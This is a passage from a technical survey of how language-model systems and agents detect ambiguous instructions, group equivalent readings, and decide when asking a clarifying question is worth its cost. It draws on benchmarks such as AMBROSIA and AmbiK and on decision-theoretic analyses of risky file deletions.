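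The list format is not enough by itself, though. On AMBROSIA, the untrained 4B model scored 0.0% with samples and 2.3% with a list, and training raised the list score to 71.8% in the same answers-only format. On the conversational questions, ten samples gave 18.7% full coverage and an untrained list gave 35.8%. When Saparina and Lapata removed the written analysis before the list, coverage fell to 14.6%, below that of the samples. Most of the gain therefore comes from considering the alternatives before answering, and from training the model to do so.

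### Can samples stand in for a forest?

A developer could sample several readings from a language model, merge the parts they share, and store the differences as packed nodes. The result would look like a parse forest but would not support the same conclusions. If a parse forest has no packed node, the grammar allows only one structure. Ten identical samples show only that the model is much more likely to produce one reading, which might happen even when the instruction is evenly ambiguous. Sample frequencies also don't reliably estimate how many users want each reading. If nine samples in ten delete only old logs, it doesn't follow that nine users in ten want the other logs kept.

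Merging can still add readings that a plain list lacks. If one sample differs from the rest on a bracketing and another on what "it" refers to, two packed nodes represent all four combinations, including one that no sample contained. Merging cannot, however, add an alternative that is missing from every sample.

Written lists, by contrast, can be too short to hold every combination of readings. IntentRL stops at five readings, which is enough for AMBROSIA, where no question has more than three. But an instruction with three independent ambiguities of two readings each has eight. About 7% of the Google questions that AmbigQA's annotators studied have more than five readings, and one has 41. If a model instead listed each ambiguity with its options, it would need only three entries to cover the eight readings. The list would then be compact like a parse forest, but it would not be guaranteed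 to include every ambiguity.

### Missing readings and spurious ones

*Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes AIR, a system that lists readings one at a time in separate model calls. In the first call, the model states the likeliest interpretation. The second call gives the model that interpretation and asks for a genuinely different one, and each further call includes everything found so far. The search ends when a call finds nothing new or the list reaches five. AIR then writes a query for each interpretation and drops any interpretation whose results duplicate another's.

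AIR needs no special training. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found almost as many of the valid readings as IntentRL on AMBROSIA's 440 clear and ambiguous test questions, and it listed far fewer invalid ones. Yin and colleagues found that IntentRL produced more distinct results than the references contain for 76% of the questions, compared with 33% for AIR. The output was exactly right, with nothing missing or extra, for 20% of the questions with IntentRL and 49% with AIR. AIR also performed better than IntentRL when the model had access only to the names of tables and columns, not their contents, as a company with private data might require. AIR is slow, taking about 40 seconds per question.

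In AIR, the model estimates how plausible each alternative is, and the developer sets the minimum plausibility for accepting one. Accepting every alternative gave a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.71, while accepting none gave 0.72 and 0.86. Yin and colleagues recommend erring on the side of more readings, since a missed reading can produce a wrong answer without warning, while an extra one only means asking the user a question. Missing a reading is worse for an agent that deletes files, but users would soon stop reading the questions if every request led to an extra one.

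These scores also depend on who wrote the reference list, and some readings that appear spurious are better than the references. For a request to find lobbies or terraces that "can accommodate 500 people", AMBROSIA's reference query looks for a size of exactly 500. AIR looked for 500 or more, which is what an event planner would want, but the benchmark counted it as wrong.

### What stronger models add

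One response to the poor results of prompting was to train a small model, and another would be to wait for better models. In November 2026, Xu and colleagues compared several methods on 150 AMBROSIA questions, 90 ambiguous and 60 clear, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. In this table, coverage is the number of ambiguous questions for which the output contained every reading, and precision refers to the clear questions.

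| Method | Sonnet 5.5: coverage | Sonnet 5.5: precision | GPT-6 Sol: coverage | GPT-6 Sol: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt that asks for all readings | 26 | 49.1% | 18 | 61.4% |
| The same prompt, three times | 31 | 49.0% | 24 | 58.8% |
| Two-stage method, with prompts only | 30 | 47.1% | 54 | 43.7% |
| Decide first, then answer each reading | 32 | 62.6% | 37 | 66.7% |

The last row is the paper's own method. One call decides whether the request is ambiguous and, if so, writes out its interpretations, and a separate call then answers each one. Because a clear request gets a single answer, this method has the highest precision in the table for both models. Even the best coverage in the table, 54 of 90 ambiguous questions, leaves two in five with a reading missing, and it comes with the lowest precision. IntentRL scored 74.1% on different questions, so the scores can't be compared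 directly, but prompting alone clearly does not get current models to list readings reliably.

Paraphrasing introduced errors of its own. On the calculation requests, which are longer, the two-stage method with Sonnet returned both versions for only 10 of 111, while the single prompt did so for 64. The rewritten questions usually kept the choice at issue but lost something else, such as a formula or an output column. Xu and colleagues therefore tested leaving the request as it was and adding one clause, for example "Divide the average price by the average duration." Models computed 80.7% of the readings correctly this way, as many as from requests written to be clear from the start. They computed 8.5 percentage points fewer correctly from rewritten requests.

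An agent can do the same with the log instruction by keeping the user's sentence and adding either "The age limit applies to both" or "The age limit applies only to the backups." Reusing the sentence resembles the sharing in a parse forest, and it also prevents a language model from making copying errors.

### Constraining the model with a grammar

A language model can be combined with a grammar through *constrained decoding*, in which a program blocks any token that would break the grammar of the output language as the model writes. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used it for every model they ran themselves, so that each output was a valid logical formula, but the models' scores were still mostly zero. The grammar describes the formulas rather than the English sentence, and it accepts a formula for either reading.

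A type checker, which tests whether each operation suits its data, has the same limit. It would reject a query that compares a film's title with a sum of money, but it would accept IntentRL's query for rows whose genre is both horror and thriller, which always returns nothing because a row can have only one genre. Such checks remove impossible outputs, but the model still has to generate the possible ones.

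Jiang and colleagues also use the constraint to make alternatives more likely. Before any question arrives, their program stores all the table and column names in a *prefix tree*, whose branches show which tokens can continue a name. While the model writes a name, the program permits only those tokens. It also raises the scores of names related in meaning to the one the model ranks highest. A *score* is the number from which the model computes a probability.

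In the "German books" example, suppose "author" has a score of 10 and "publisher", the runner-up, has 4. The gap of 6 makes "publisher" about 400 times less likely. The program takes a fixed fraction of the gap, say 0.7, which gives 4.2, and multiplies it by the similarity of the two names. If the similarity is 0.9, "publisher" gains 3.78 and rises to 7.78. That makes it only about nine times less likely than "author", so beam search has a good chance of keeping it. An unrelated name with the same starting score and a similarity of 0.1 would gain only 0.42. Since the fraction is below 1, no name can overtake the model's first choice.

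The method found more readings than ordinary beam search and took only about 10% longer. It works because these readings differ in a name, and the database supplies a complete list of names. The two readings of the log instruction use the same names and differ in how they are bracketed, so raising the score of a related name would not help. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested only AMBROSIA's questions about tables and columns and left out those about scope and attachment.

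A parser could list the possible bracketings of an instruction. A language model could then put each one into words, discard those that make no sense, and add readings that depend on word meanings, pronouns or missing details. The parser would return both structures of the log instruction without ranking them, whereas Llama chose the same side of this kind of ambiguity 98% of the time. The combined list would include every valid reading that comes from a structure in the grammar, provided that the model did not discard one. It could still miss other readings if the model did not propose them.

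## Grouping readings that lead to the same action

A list of readings can be much longer than the list of things a system could do. "Put the block in the box on the table in the kitchen" has five parse trees, which Church and Patil call five interpretations. Suppose there is only one block, one box, one table and one kitchen, and that the block is in the box, the box is on the table and the table is in the kitchen. Every description in the five trees then fits its object, and only three outcomes are possible:

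| Where the block ends up | Trees | What the trees disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| In the box, where it already is | 1 and 2 | Whether "in the kitchen" describes the table or the box |
| On the table | 3 | |
| Elsewhere in the kitchen | 4 and 5 | Whether "on the table" describes the box or the block |

If the five trees are equally likely, the entropy is 2.32 bits over the trees but only 1.52 over the outcomes. The gap widens as the command grows. With nine prepositional phrases, there are 4,862 trees but only nine destinations, one for each place where the destination could begin. These destinations are the alternatives in the forest's top node, so a program can find them without listing any trees.

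The number of trees in a group is poor evidence of what the user wants. Of the 4,862 trees, 1,430 start the destination at the first phrase and only 196 at the fifth. A system that treated all trees as equally likely would give the first destination a probability of 29% and the fifth a probability of 4%, only because a long phrase has more bracketings than two short ones.

Readings that differ only inside a noun phrase can be grouped only if the phrase refers to the same thing in each. In "Delete the report about the customer from Berlin", either the report or the customer may be from Berlin. If the folder holds one report, written in Berlin about a Berlin customer, both trees refer to the same file. But if it holds one report written in Berlin about a Munich customer and another written in Munich about a Berlin customer, the trees refer to different files. The parse forest is the same in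 both cases, so a system has to look in the folder before it can group the trees.

### Equivalence in a situation

Let do(r, s) be the result of carrying out reading r when the world is in state s. Two readings are equivalent in s if

do(r₁, s) = do(r₂, s)

They are equivalent in general only if this holds for every possible state. The log instruction's two readings are equivalent on a server with no recent logs, but not once a recent log appears there, because only one reading calls for deleting it.

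The task determines how many states matter. If the user wants the files deleted now, the readings only need to agree in the present state. For a script that runs every night, the readings need to agree in every state the script will run in.

The developer also has to decide which results count when comparing readings. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) compares programs by their outputs and ignores speed, memory use and coding style. An agent can't compare readings by the end result alone. Moving a file to a trash folder and erasing it both clear the directory, but the user can undo only the move.

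### Comparing formulas and comparing results

If a system has a logical form for each reading, it can test whether the formulas are *logically equivalent*, meaning true in exactly the same states. This test never merges readings that could later differ. It also keeps readings separate when they match only because of the facts, as the log readings do on a server without recent logs. A developer can add such facts as premises, and a theorem prover may then be able to show that both readings delete the same files. But no procedure can settle equivalence for every pair of formulas in first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some", so the system also needs a rule for when the prover finds no answer, and the safe rule is to keep the readings separate.

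The system can also compute and compare the results of each reading, as Saparina and Lapata's training program did to recognise a correct database query. For a deletion, an agent can compare the lists of files that each reading would remove. Some actions, such as sending an email, have no harmless trial run, so the agent has to compare the recipients and text it would use. Comparing results is usually easier than proving that two readings are equivalent, but it shows only that they agree in the states the system tries.

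### Comparing texts

When the readings exist only as English sentences, a system can test for *mutual entailment*: two sentences mean the same if each follows from the other. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used this test to group a language model's answers to a question:

1. The model answers the same question several times.
2. A smaller model compares the answers in pairs and groups those that entail each other. It sees the question too, because "Paris" by itself entails nothing, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris."
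3. A program adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy over the groups, which they call *semantic entropy*.

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three wordings is 1.36 bits. Merging the two Paris answers gives groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits. (The paper's figures, 0.94 and 0.33, use natural logarithms.) When they checked 300 answers by hand, the smaller model's judgments of equivalence were right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

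Whether two answers count as equivalent also depends on the purpose. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, report a case in which some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and others gave only 1998. The exact date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the exact date, so the program put the answers in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain. The difference probably didn't matter to the person asking, but it would matter in an instruction to delete a backup, because many backups may share a year.

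A command is neither true nor false, so before applying the entailment test, the system has to turn each reading into a statement about the outcome, such as "No logs will remain." These statements must be unambiguous, or the result will depend on how the entailment model interprets them. The test must also run in both directions, because a one-way test would merge readings that can lead to different emails. For example, "All managers get the same report" entails "Every manager gets a report", but the reverse is not true.

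A newer method, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), does not use entailment. It represents each answer as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and groups answers whose embeddings are close together. That may suit factual answers, but it looks risky for readings of an instruction. "Delete all the logs" and "Delete all the old logs" differ by one word, so their embeddings are likely to be close even though they call for different actions.

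### Not knowing the answer and not knowing the question

Semantic entropy was designed to predict wrong answers. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on 30 combinations of models and tasks, with ten answers per question. They scored how well it ranked right answers as more certain than wrong ones, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, and entropy over wordings averaged 0.691.

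High semantic entropy doesn't show why a model's answers differ. For example, a question about when the first Harry Potter film came out may refer to the London premiere or the release in cinemas. A model that knows both dates may give each one in half its answers. A model that takes the question to be about the cinema release, but can't recall the date, may also split its answers evenly between two dates. The semantic entropy is one bit in both cases. Asking the user which event they mean would help the first model, but the second needs to look up the date.

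Researchers call uncertainty in the input *aleatoric* and uncertainty from missing knowledge *epistemic*. Farquhar and colleagues say their analysis does not distinguish the two. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classifies semantic entropy as aleatoric, but only relative to one model. If that model has never learned a date, its guesses raise the entropy just as an unclear question would.

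In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could separate the two causes themselves. They showed each of six models ten of its own answers to a question and let it answer, ask for clarification or decline. Of the Google questions they used, 58.5% were ambiguous. Among the questions for which a model asked for clarification, 55% to 64% were ambiguous, depending on the model, so the choice to ask had little to do with ambiguity. Some models attributed their own errors to ambiguity that wasn't there. When their answers named different actors for the same role, they attributed the difference to multiple adaptations of the film that did not exist.

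Entropy that remains after the user clarifies the question is more likely to come from missing knowledge. In the same study, clarification reduced semantic entropy by 54% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but by only 1.7% for OLMo3 7B, a small model that often lacked the facts to answer even a clear question.

A system that lists readings before working out actions can tell why its proposed actions differ. The instruction is unclear if different readings lead to different actions. But if the system proposes different actions for the *same* reading, the uncertainty is about how to carry that reading out, and asking what the user meant won't help.

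### Running candidate programs

Programs are easier to compare than sentences because a computer can run them. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, used this to detect unclear programming requests:

1. A language model writes a few test inputs, including unusual ones. A program then makes many variations, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
2. The model writes several programs for the request.
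3. Every program runs on every input. If the outputs always match, the system treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs.
4. If some outputs differ, the system groups the programs by their outputs. The model then compares one program from each group and writes questions about the differences.

For "Write a function to sort a list of elements", some programs may sort in ascending order and others in descending order, so the system asks which order the user wants. It flagged 140 of 427 short Python tasks as unclear and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. After people answered, GPT-4's success rate on all the tasks rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. The people answering could see the tests the finished program had to pass, so they knew the intended behaviour better than some users would.

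Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, showed users the test cases themselves. Their system, TiCoder, runs each test on all the candidate programs and gives priority to one that about half of them pass, because either answer from the user then removes about half the candidates. In a study with 15 participants, people who reviewed five programs without this help judged them correctly 40% of the time. Those who first accepted or rejected two tests were right 84% of the time. A group that had to supply the expected outputs was right 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement over working without help. One task was to find the smallest number missing from [1, 2, 4, 6], counting from 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to write the answer wrote 3.

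In *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues define a programming request as ambiguous if it has two plausible interpretations and at least one input for which their outputs differ. A request to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5] is ambiguous because it could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], or removing every repeated number, which gives [1, 3, 5]. They wrote ambiguous versions of 1,304 programming tasks and found that models often produced programs with conflicting behaviour for the same request.

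The word "plausible" matters in that definition. One of their examples asks for "the product of the digits" of a number. For 3526, one program multiplies all the digits and returns 180, and another multiplies only the odd ones and returns 15. Few readers would think that the request allows the second program. Outputs can also differ because of a bug, so someone still has to judge whether the request is the reason for the difference.

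All the programs a model writes can also follow the same wrong reading. Jia and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a program to delete "repeating" connections from a network, and included an example showing that every copy should be deleted. All 20 programs it wrote wrongly kept one copy, and they formed a single group with a semantic entropy of zero.

The method is also hard to apply to some of the work agents do. Mu and colleagues note that it does not suit programs that take files as input and may not work for programs that return no output. A clean-up script has both features. To compare two such scripts, a developer would have to build test copies of the file system and check which files remain after each run.

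### Readings that differ only in a rare case

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, points out that tests check a program on finitely many inputs, while a proof can cover every possible input. Two readings may therefore agree on every case tried and still differ on others.

One of Yang and colleagues' examples shows how easily this happens. "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it" may refer to the unique elements of the sorted list or of the original one. Their program for the second reading collects the elements in a Python *set*, which removes duplicates and has no guaranteed order. They give [4, 3, 3, 1, 2, 5, 1] as an input that separates the readings. In the standard version of Python, however, a set of small whole numbers comes out in increasing order, so both programs return [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. No list containing only numbers from 0 to 7 will separate them. The list [8,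 1] does, because the program for the first reading returns [1, 8] and the program for the second returns [8, 1].

Random testing can easily miss rare differences between readings. If two readings differ on one input in a thousand, a test of 100 random inputs has about a 90% chance of missing the difference, and it takes almost 3,000 inputs to reduce that chance to 5%.

Worse, the rare case may be the one where the wrong reading does harm. Suppose a server moves its logs elsewhere every night, and a clean-up script runs an hour later. On ordinary nights no recent logs are left on the server, so the script deletes the same files under either reading of the log instruction. The readings differ only when the transfer fails. The recent logs are then still on the server, there may be no other copy, and an engineer will need them to find out what went wrong. A developer who tested the script on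 a year of ordinary nights would conclude that the readings were equivalent.

It is better to search deliberately for an input on which two candidates give different results. Some earlier tools for generating programs did this with a constraint solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. Fakhoury and colleagues consider this infeasible for general-purpose programming languages, but it is much easier for a command that selects files by type and age. Comparing the two conditions in the log instruction shows that the readings differ exactly when a log is 30 days old or newer.

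The system can then add that condition to the script as a check. On ordinary nights the script finds no recent logs and deletes the old files without asking. If it finds a recent log, it leaves that log in place and asks the user which reading they meant.

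## Deciding whether to ask, and which question

When the clean-up script finds a recent log, the two readings of its instruction lead to different actions, and the script can either ask the user or pick one. Decision theory has a rule for weighing the time and attention a question takes from the user against the damage a wrong guess would do.

Let P(r) be the probability that the user meant reading r, and let L(a, r) be the loss from taking action a in that case. If the system acts now, the best it can do is choose the action with the lowest expected loss:

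loss now = the minimum, over actions a, of the sum over r of P(r) × L(a, r)

If it learns the reading first, it can choose the best action for that reading:

loss once known = the sum over r of P(r) × the minimum, over actions a, of L(a, r)

The system should ask if the first amount minus the second exceeds the loss from asking. Decision theorists call this difference the *expected value of perfect information*. Applying it to a question assumes that the user's answer will settle which reading is correct.

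### The log instruction in numbers

The wide deletion removes all the logs, and the narrow deletion removes only those older than 30 days. Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to deleting too much, which nobody can undo, 1 to deleting too little, and 0.5 to asking a question. The right deletion has a loss of zero, so the loss once the reading is known is zero.

| Probability that the user meant the wide deletion | Expected loss of the wide deletion | Expected loss of the narrow deletion | Best choice |
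|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 0.2 | Narrow deletion |
| 80% | 20 | 0.8 | Ask |
| 99% | 1 | 0.99 | Ask |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.999 | Wide deletion |

When there is an 80% chance that the user meant the broader deletion, acting on that reading has an expected loss of 20. The less likely narrow deletion has an expected loss of only 0.8, and asking has a lower one still. When the chance is 20%, the narrow deletion's expected loss is 0.2, which is lower than that of asking.

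The system is equally uncertain in these two cases, with an entropy of 0.72 bits in each, but it should ask in only one. A question is most valuable at about 99%, where the entropy is only 0.08 bits. If a developer told the system to ask whenever it was less than 90% sure, it would therefore ask an unnecessary question at 20% and make a dangerous deletion at 95%.

The probability doesn't have to be precise, since asking is the best choice anywhere between 50% and 99.5%. The losses matter more. If asking carried a loss of 1 instead of 0.5, the system should never ask, because the narrow deletion never has an expected loss above 1. If both mistakes carried a loss of 1, as they might in a film search, asking would never be worthwhile even at a loss of 0.5, because the likelier of two readings is wrong at most half the time.

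### Acting without a question

The narrow deletion is low-risk because it does only what both readings call for. A system can do it immediately and then ask about the rest: "I deleted the logs and backups older than 30 days. There are 14 newer logs. Should I delete them too?" The user can answer later or not at all, and the only loss in the meantime is the disk space the newer logs take up.

The readings of many instructions have no useful part in common. The readings of the block command put the block in three different places, and an agent can't combine them. Doing only the shared part can also be worse than following either reading in full. If an agent moves only the files that both readings cover, it may leave a program split between two servers and unable to run.

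The system can also act on one reading and state its assumption, which lowers the loss from a wrong guess if the user can still correct it. Suppose that saying "I kept the recent logs" halves the loss from deleting too little, because the user doesn't have to discover the leftover files. At 80%, the expected loss of the narrow deletion falls from 0.8 to 0.4, which is less than the loss from asking a question. Stating the assumption after a wide deletion wouldn't bring back any logs.

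For requests that only need information, the system can return several answers. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, compare this with guessing and asking by putting all three on one scale:

reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the final answer

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, α is the penalty for asking a question, and β is the penalty for each word. One of their examples is a question about how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could mean the men's or the women's team. Suppose that covering both teams, or asking which one the user means, would raise the expected accuracy by 15 points. Asking is worthwhile if α is 2 but not if α is 20. If covering both teams adds 12 words, it loses 8.4 points when β is 0.7, so it is also worthwhile. When β is 5, it loses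 60 points, and if α is also 20, the system should guess.

The costs depend on the situation. A long answer is easy to skim on a large screen but tiresome to listen to while driving.

### Choosing the question

If a system does ask, some questions will tell it more than others. The *information gain* of a question is the entropy of the readings before the answer, minus the expected entropy afterwards:

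gain = H(R) − the sum over answers of P(answer) × H(R given that answer)

The five equally probable trees of "Put the block in the box on the table in the kitchen" have an entropy of 2.32 bits. Here are three questions about them:

| Question | How the answers divide the trees | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Where should the block end up: in the box, on the table, or elsewhere in the kitchen? | 2, 1 and 2 | 1.52 bits |
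| Does "in the box" describe the block? | 3 and 2 | 0.97 bits |
| Should the block go onto the table? | 1 and 4 | 0.72 bits |

For the first question, two of the answers each leave two trees, or one bit of uncertainty, and the third leaves one tree and no uncertainty. The expected remaining entropy is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 bits, so the gain is 1.52 bits. A yes-or-no question can gain at most one bit.

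The first question comes from the packed node at the top of the forest. Every tree contains exactly one of that node's three alternatives, so the alternatives can serve as the answers. The lower packed nodes don't suit a first question because they matter only for some destinations.

The system should calculate a question's gain over groups of readings that lead to the same action, so that a question whose answer wouldn't change the action has zero gain.

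Information gain also does not measure how harmful each mistake would be. In the earlier example of six evenly split harmless ambiguities and a dangerous one split 60–40, a question about a harmless one gains one bit and a question about the dangerous one gains 0.97. A system that ranked questions by information gain would therefore ask about all the harmless ones first. It can avoid this by applying the decision rule to each possible question, comparing the loss of acting now with the expected loss of the best action after each answer. Information gain is a good substitute for this comparison when all mistakes are about equally harmful.

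### Testing questions on candidate solutions

Without a forest, a system has to find some other way to predict how a question would divide the readings. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, use a sample of possible solutions:

1. The language model proposes solutions that fit everything the user has said so far.
2. It proposes several questions.
3. For each question, the system works out what the answer would be if each solution were the right one.
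4. It asks the question with the highest information gain and adds the user's answer to the requirements.

The method weights all solutions equally, because the model's own probabilities may not match what this user wants. The best question then divides the solutions most evenly, and an even split among n answers gives log n of information. More answers therefore give more information, and the most informative question would list every solution and ask which one is right. Kobalczyk and colleagues reject that question because the user would have to examine every solution, and they prefer questions with few possible answers.

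They first tried the method on a guessing game with yes-or-no questions about animals. The model could ask ten questions, and at each turn the system compared five candidate questions against 20 candidate animals. The score measured how high the right animal came in a list of ten guesses, from 0 if it was missing to 10 if it came first. There were 15 animals to find, and the scores after the tenth question were:

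| How the system chose its questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain, with equal weights | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Information gain, weighted by the model's probabilities | 4.1 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| The model picked from its own five questions | 5.1 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| The model wrote a single question | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.9 |

Using the model's probabilities lowered the score for all three models. But the animals to find included a pangolin and an emperor scorpion, so a preference for common animals was bound to lower the score. People's real intentions are less arbitrary, and good estimates of them might help.

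The second experiment used programming tasks from two benchmarks, HumanEval and the harder APPS. One HumanEval task is to count sentences that start with the word "I", which leaves open whether "I'm" counts. The system could ask the user to confirm a test case, or it could give an input and ask for the correct output. The benchmark's reference program played the user. After four questions, GPT-4o mini wrote correct programs at these rates:

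| Type of question | HumanEval | APPS |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 71% | about 36% |
| Confirm a test case that the model wrote | 79.6% | 62.9% |
| Confirm a test case chosen by information gain | 81.5% | 75.3% |
| Give the output for an input that the model wrote | 83.5% | 75.1% |
| Give the output for an input chosen by information gain | 83.8% | 87.2% |

On APPS, choosing questions by information gain added about 12 points for both types of question. On HumanEval it added two points or less, although the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 15 points there on confirmations. Some of the improvement is unrelated to ambiguity, because Kobalczyk and colleagues selected tasks that the models sometimes failed, whether or not the tasks were ambiguous. They note that extra examples can help a model even when the task is clear.

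Supplying an output gave the best results, but the outputs came from a reference program, which is always right, whereas people in the TiCoder study sometimes got them wrong. Confirming a well-chosen test may therefore work better for human users.

The method also doesn't determine whether a request needs a question or when to stop asking, problems that Kobalczyk and colleagues leave open.

### Rationing questions

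One way to limit questions is to set a budget. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, let a system ask about a fixed percentage of requests and measure how much its results improve. Their evaluation has three stages:

1. The system ranks the requests by how much it expects a question to help, and selects as many as the budget allows.
2. For each selected request, it receives a clarifying question and the user's answer. Another model, which can see all the interpretations, writes both.
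3. The system responds, using the answer if it has one.

The questions are supplied in advance, so the score depends on whether the system picks the right requests to ask about. An ambiguous request isn't always worth asking about. "She's from Boston" could refer to the Boston in Georgia, but hardly anyone means that one. Asking also won't help if the model would get the answer wrong anyway.

Zhang and Choi's ranking method, Intent-Sim, has the model write a clarifying question and then sample ten replies that a user might give. It groups the replies by meaning and computes their entropy. When GPT-3 could ask about only 30% of the Google questions, choosing them with Intent-Sim gave 49% of the improvement from asking about all of them, compared with 30% for choosing at random. Ranking by the entropy of the model's sampled answers did equally well in that test, though Intent-Sim ranked requests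 best in four of the six combinations of model and task. Still, its ranking scores ranged from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.63 out of 1. The models date from 2023 or earlier, but the results show how hard it is to predict where a question will help.

Another approach fixes the success rate and lets the number of questions vary. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, did this with a method called KnowNo. Told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, their robot should ask which. KnowNo uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that turns a model's unreliable probabilities into a set of options with a known chance of containing the right one:

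1. A language model writes four possible next steps. The system adds a fifth option, "not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability.
2. Beforehand, people label the right option in 400 sample scenarios. Each scenario gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
3. The system sorts the scores and picks a cutoff. For a success rate of 85%, the basic method takes the 341st lowest of the 400.
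4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 minus the cutoff. It acts if one option remains and asks if there are several.

If the cutoff is 0.8, for instance, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.2. With probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02, two options remain, so the robot asks.

The right option will be in the set at least 85% of the time if new scenarios resemble the labelled ones. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because the robot then asks more often. In a test in an office kitchen, the robot asked for help in 67% of scenarios and chose a correct plan in 87%, compared with 62% when it never asked. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options labelled D and E, the method still met its target in trials without the robot, but it needed help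 in 86% of scenarios.

The guarantee limits how often the agent makes mistakes, regardless of how harmful they are, so the 15% of tasks it allows to fail could include all the dangerous ones. Suppose the model gives the wide deletion a probability of 0.97 and the narrow one 0.03. With a minimum of 0.2, only the wide deletion remains, and an agent using KnowNo would carry it out without asking. The expected loss from doing so is 3, six times the loss from asking a question.

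KnowNo also did badly on a harder test. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, each with a clear version and an ambiguous one. For example, "a ceramic mug" becomes "a mug" in a kitchen that also has a glass one. They divided the ambiguous versions into three types:

- **Preferences (42%).** Only the user knows which mug they want, so the robot should ask.
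- **Common sense (42.5%).** The robot should know to toast bread in the toaster.
- **Safety (15.5%).** The robot should know to use a microwave-safe plate, though an unnecessary question does less harm here than under common sense.

With GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, KnowNo never asked a question about any type of instruction, because these models gave almost all the probability to one option and only that option remained. With Llama 3 8B, it asked a question for 50% of the preference instructions and 52% of the clear ones. A related method, LofreeCP, asked about almost every instruction when it used Llama 2 7B. Even the best combination of method and model kept more options for the ambiguous version of an instruction than for the clear version in only 44% of pairs.

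The kitchens in KnowNo's original tests had three or four objects, while those in AmbiK have about 23 on average. All the models tested are old by now, so the result is weak evidence of how current ones would do. But it shows that a guarantee about success doesn't ensure that a robot asks about the right instructions.

### When an answer would not help

The decision rule subtracts the loss that remains once the reading is known. If the system lacks the knowledge or ability to carry out any of the readings, that loss stays high, and a question is worth little. The study by Baan and colleagues, in which six models could answer, ask or decline, gives a measure of this. They tested the models on the original Google questions and on versions that human annotators had made unambiguous:

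| Model | Accuracy on the original questions | Accuracy on the clear versions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 33.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.1% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 68.7% |

The clear versions simulate perfect answers to perfect clarifying questions. Such answers would raise Qwen3 8B's accuracy by less than a point, because the model usually lacks the facts, but would raise Gemini's by almost ten points.

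A model that lacks the facts should decline or look them up. When the models saw ten of their own answers before choosing whether to answer, ask or decline, the accuracy of Qwen3 14B rose to between 59% and 64%, depending on the prompt. It could rise far above the model's score on the clear versions because accuracy excludes questions the model declined. Declining accounted for most of the gain in the Qwen3 models, while asking and declining both contributed in Gemini. Telling Gemini about the three options, without showing it any of its answers, raised its accuracy to 67.4%, and showing it the ten answers added at most 2.4 points.

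The models still had trouble telling when to ask and when to decline. An agent can avoid part of that problem by first checking whether it can carry out each reading. If it has no permission to delete recent logs, for example, it doesn't need to ask whether the user wants them deleted.

### Giving the model the cost of a question

A developer could put the costs in the prompt and leave the decision to the model. Berant and colleagues tested this on Google questions by giving models the values of α and β and telling them to maximize the reward. They also trained a small model, Gemma 2 9B, to do the same. The table shows how often each one asked a question:

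| Cost of a question (α) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | Gemma 2 9B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.6% | 33.9% | 54.8% |
| 2 | 34.2% | 29.8% | 42.7% |
| 20 | 49.6% | 22.4% | 18.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked questions twice as often when they carried a high penalty as when they carried none. Gemini 3 Flash adjusted to the penalties in the right direction, but it gave several answers more than half the time even when each word carried a very high penalty.

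The training used simulated conversations in which one copy of the model played a user with a particular interpretation in mind and another played the assistant. For each question and each pair of costs, a program compared the possible strategies by average reward over all interpretations. Averaging matters because a blind guess is sometimes right, and a model trained on its luckiest conversations would learn to guess. The assistant then trained on the best conversations that followed the winning strategy, and the process ran three times.

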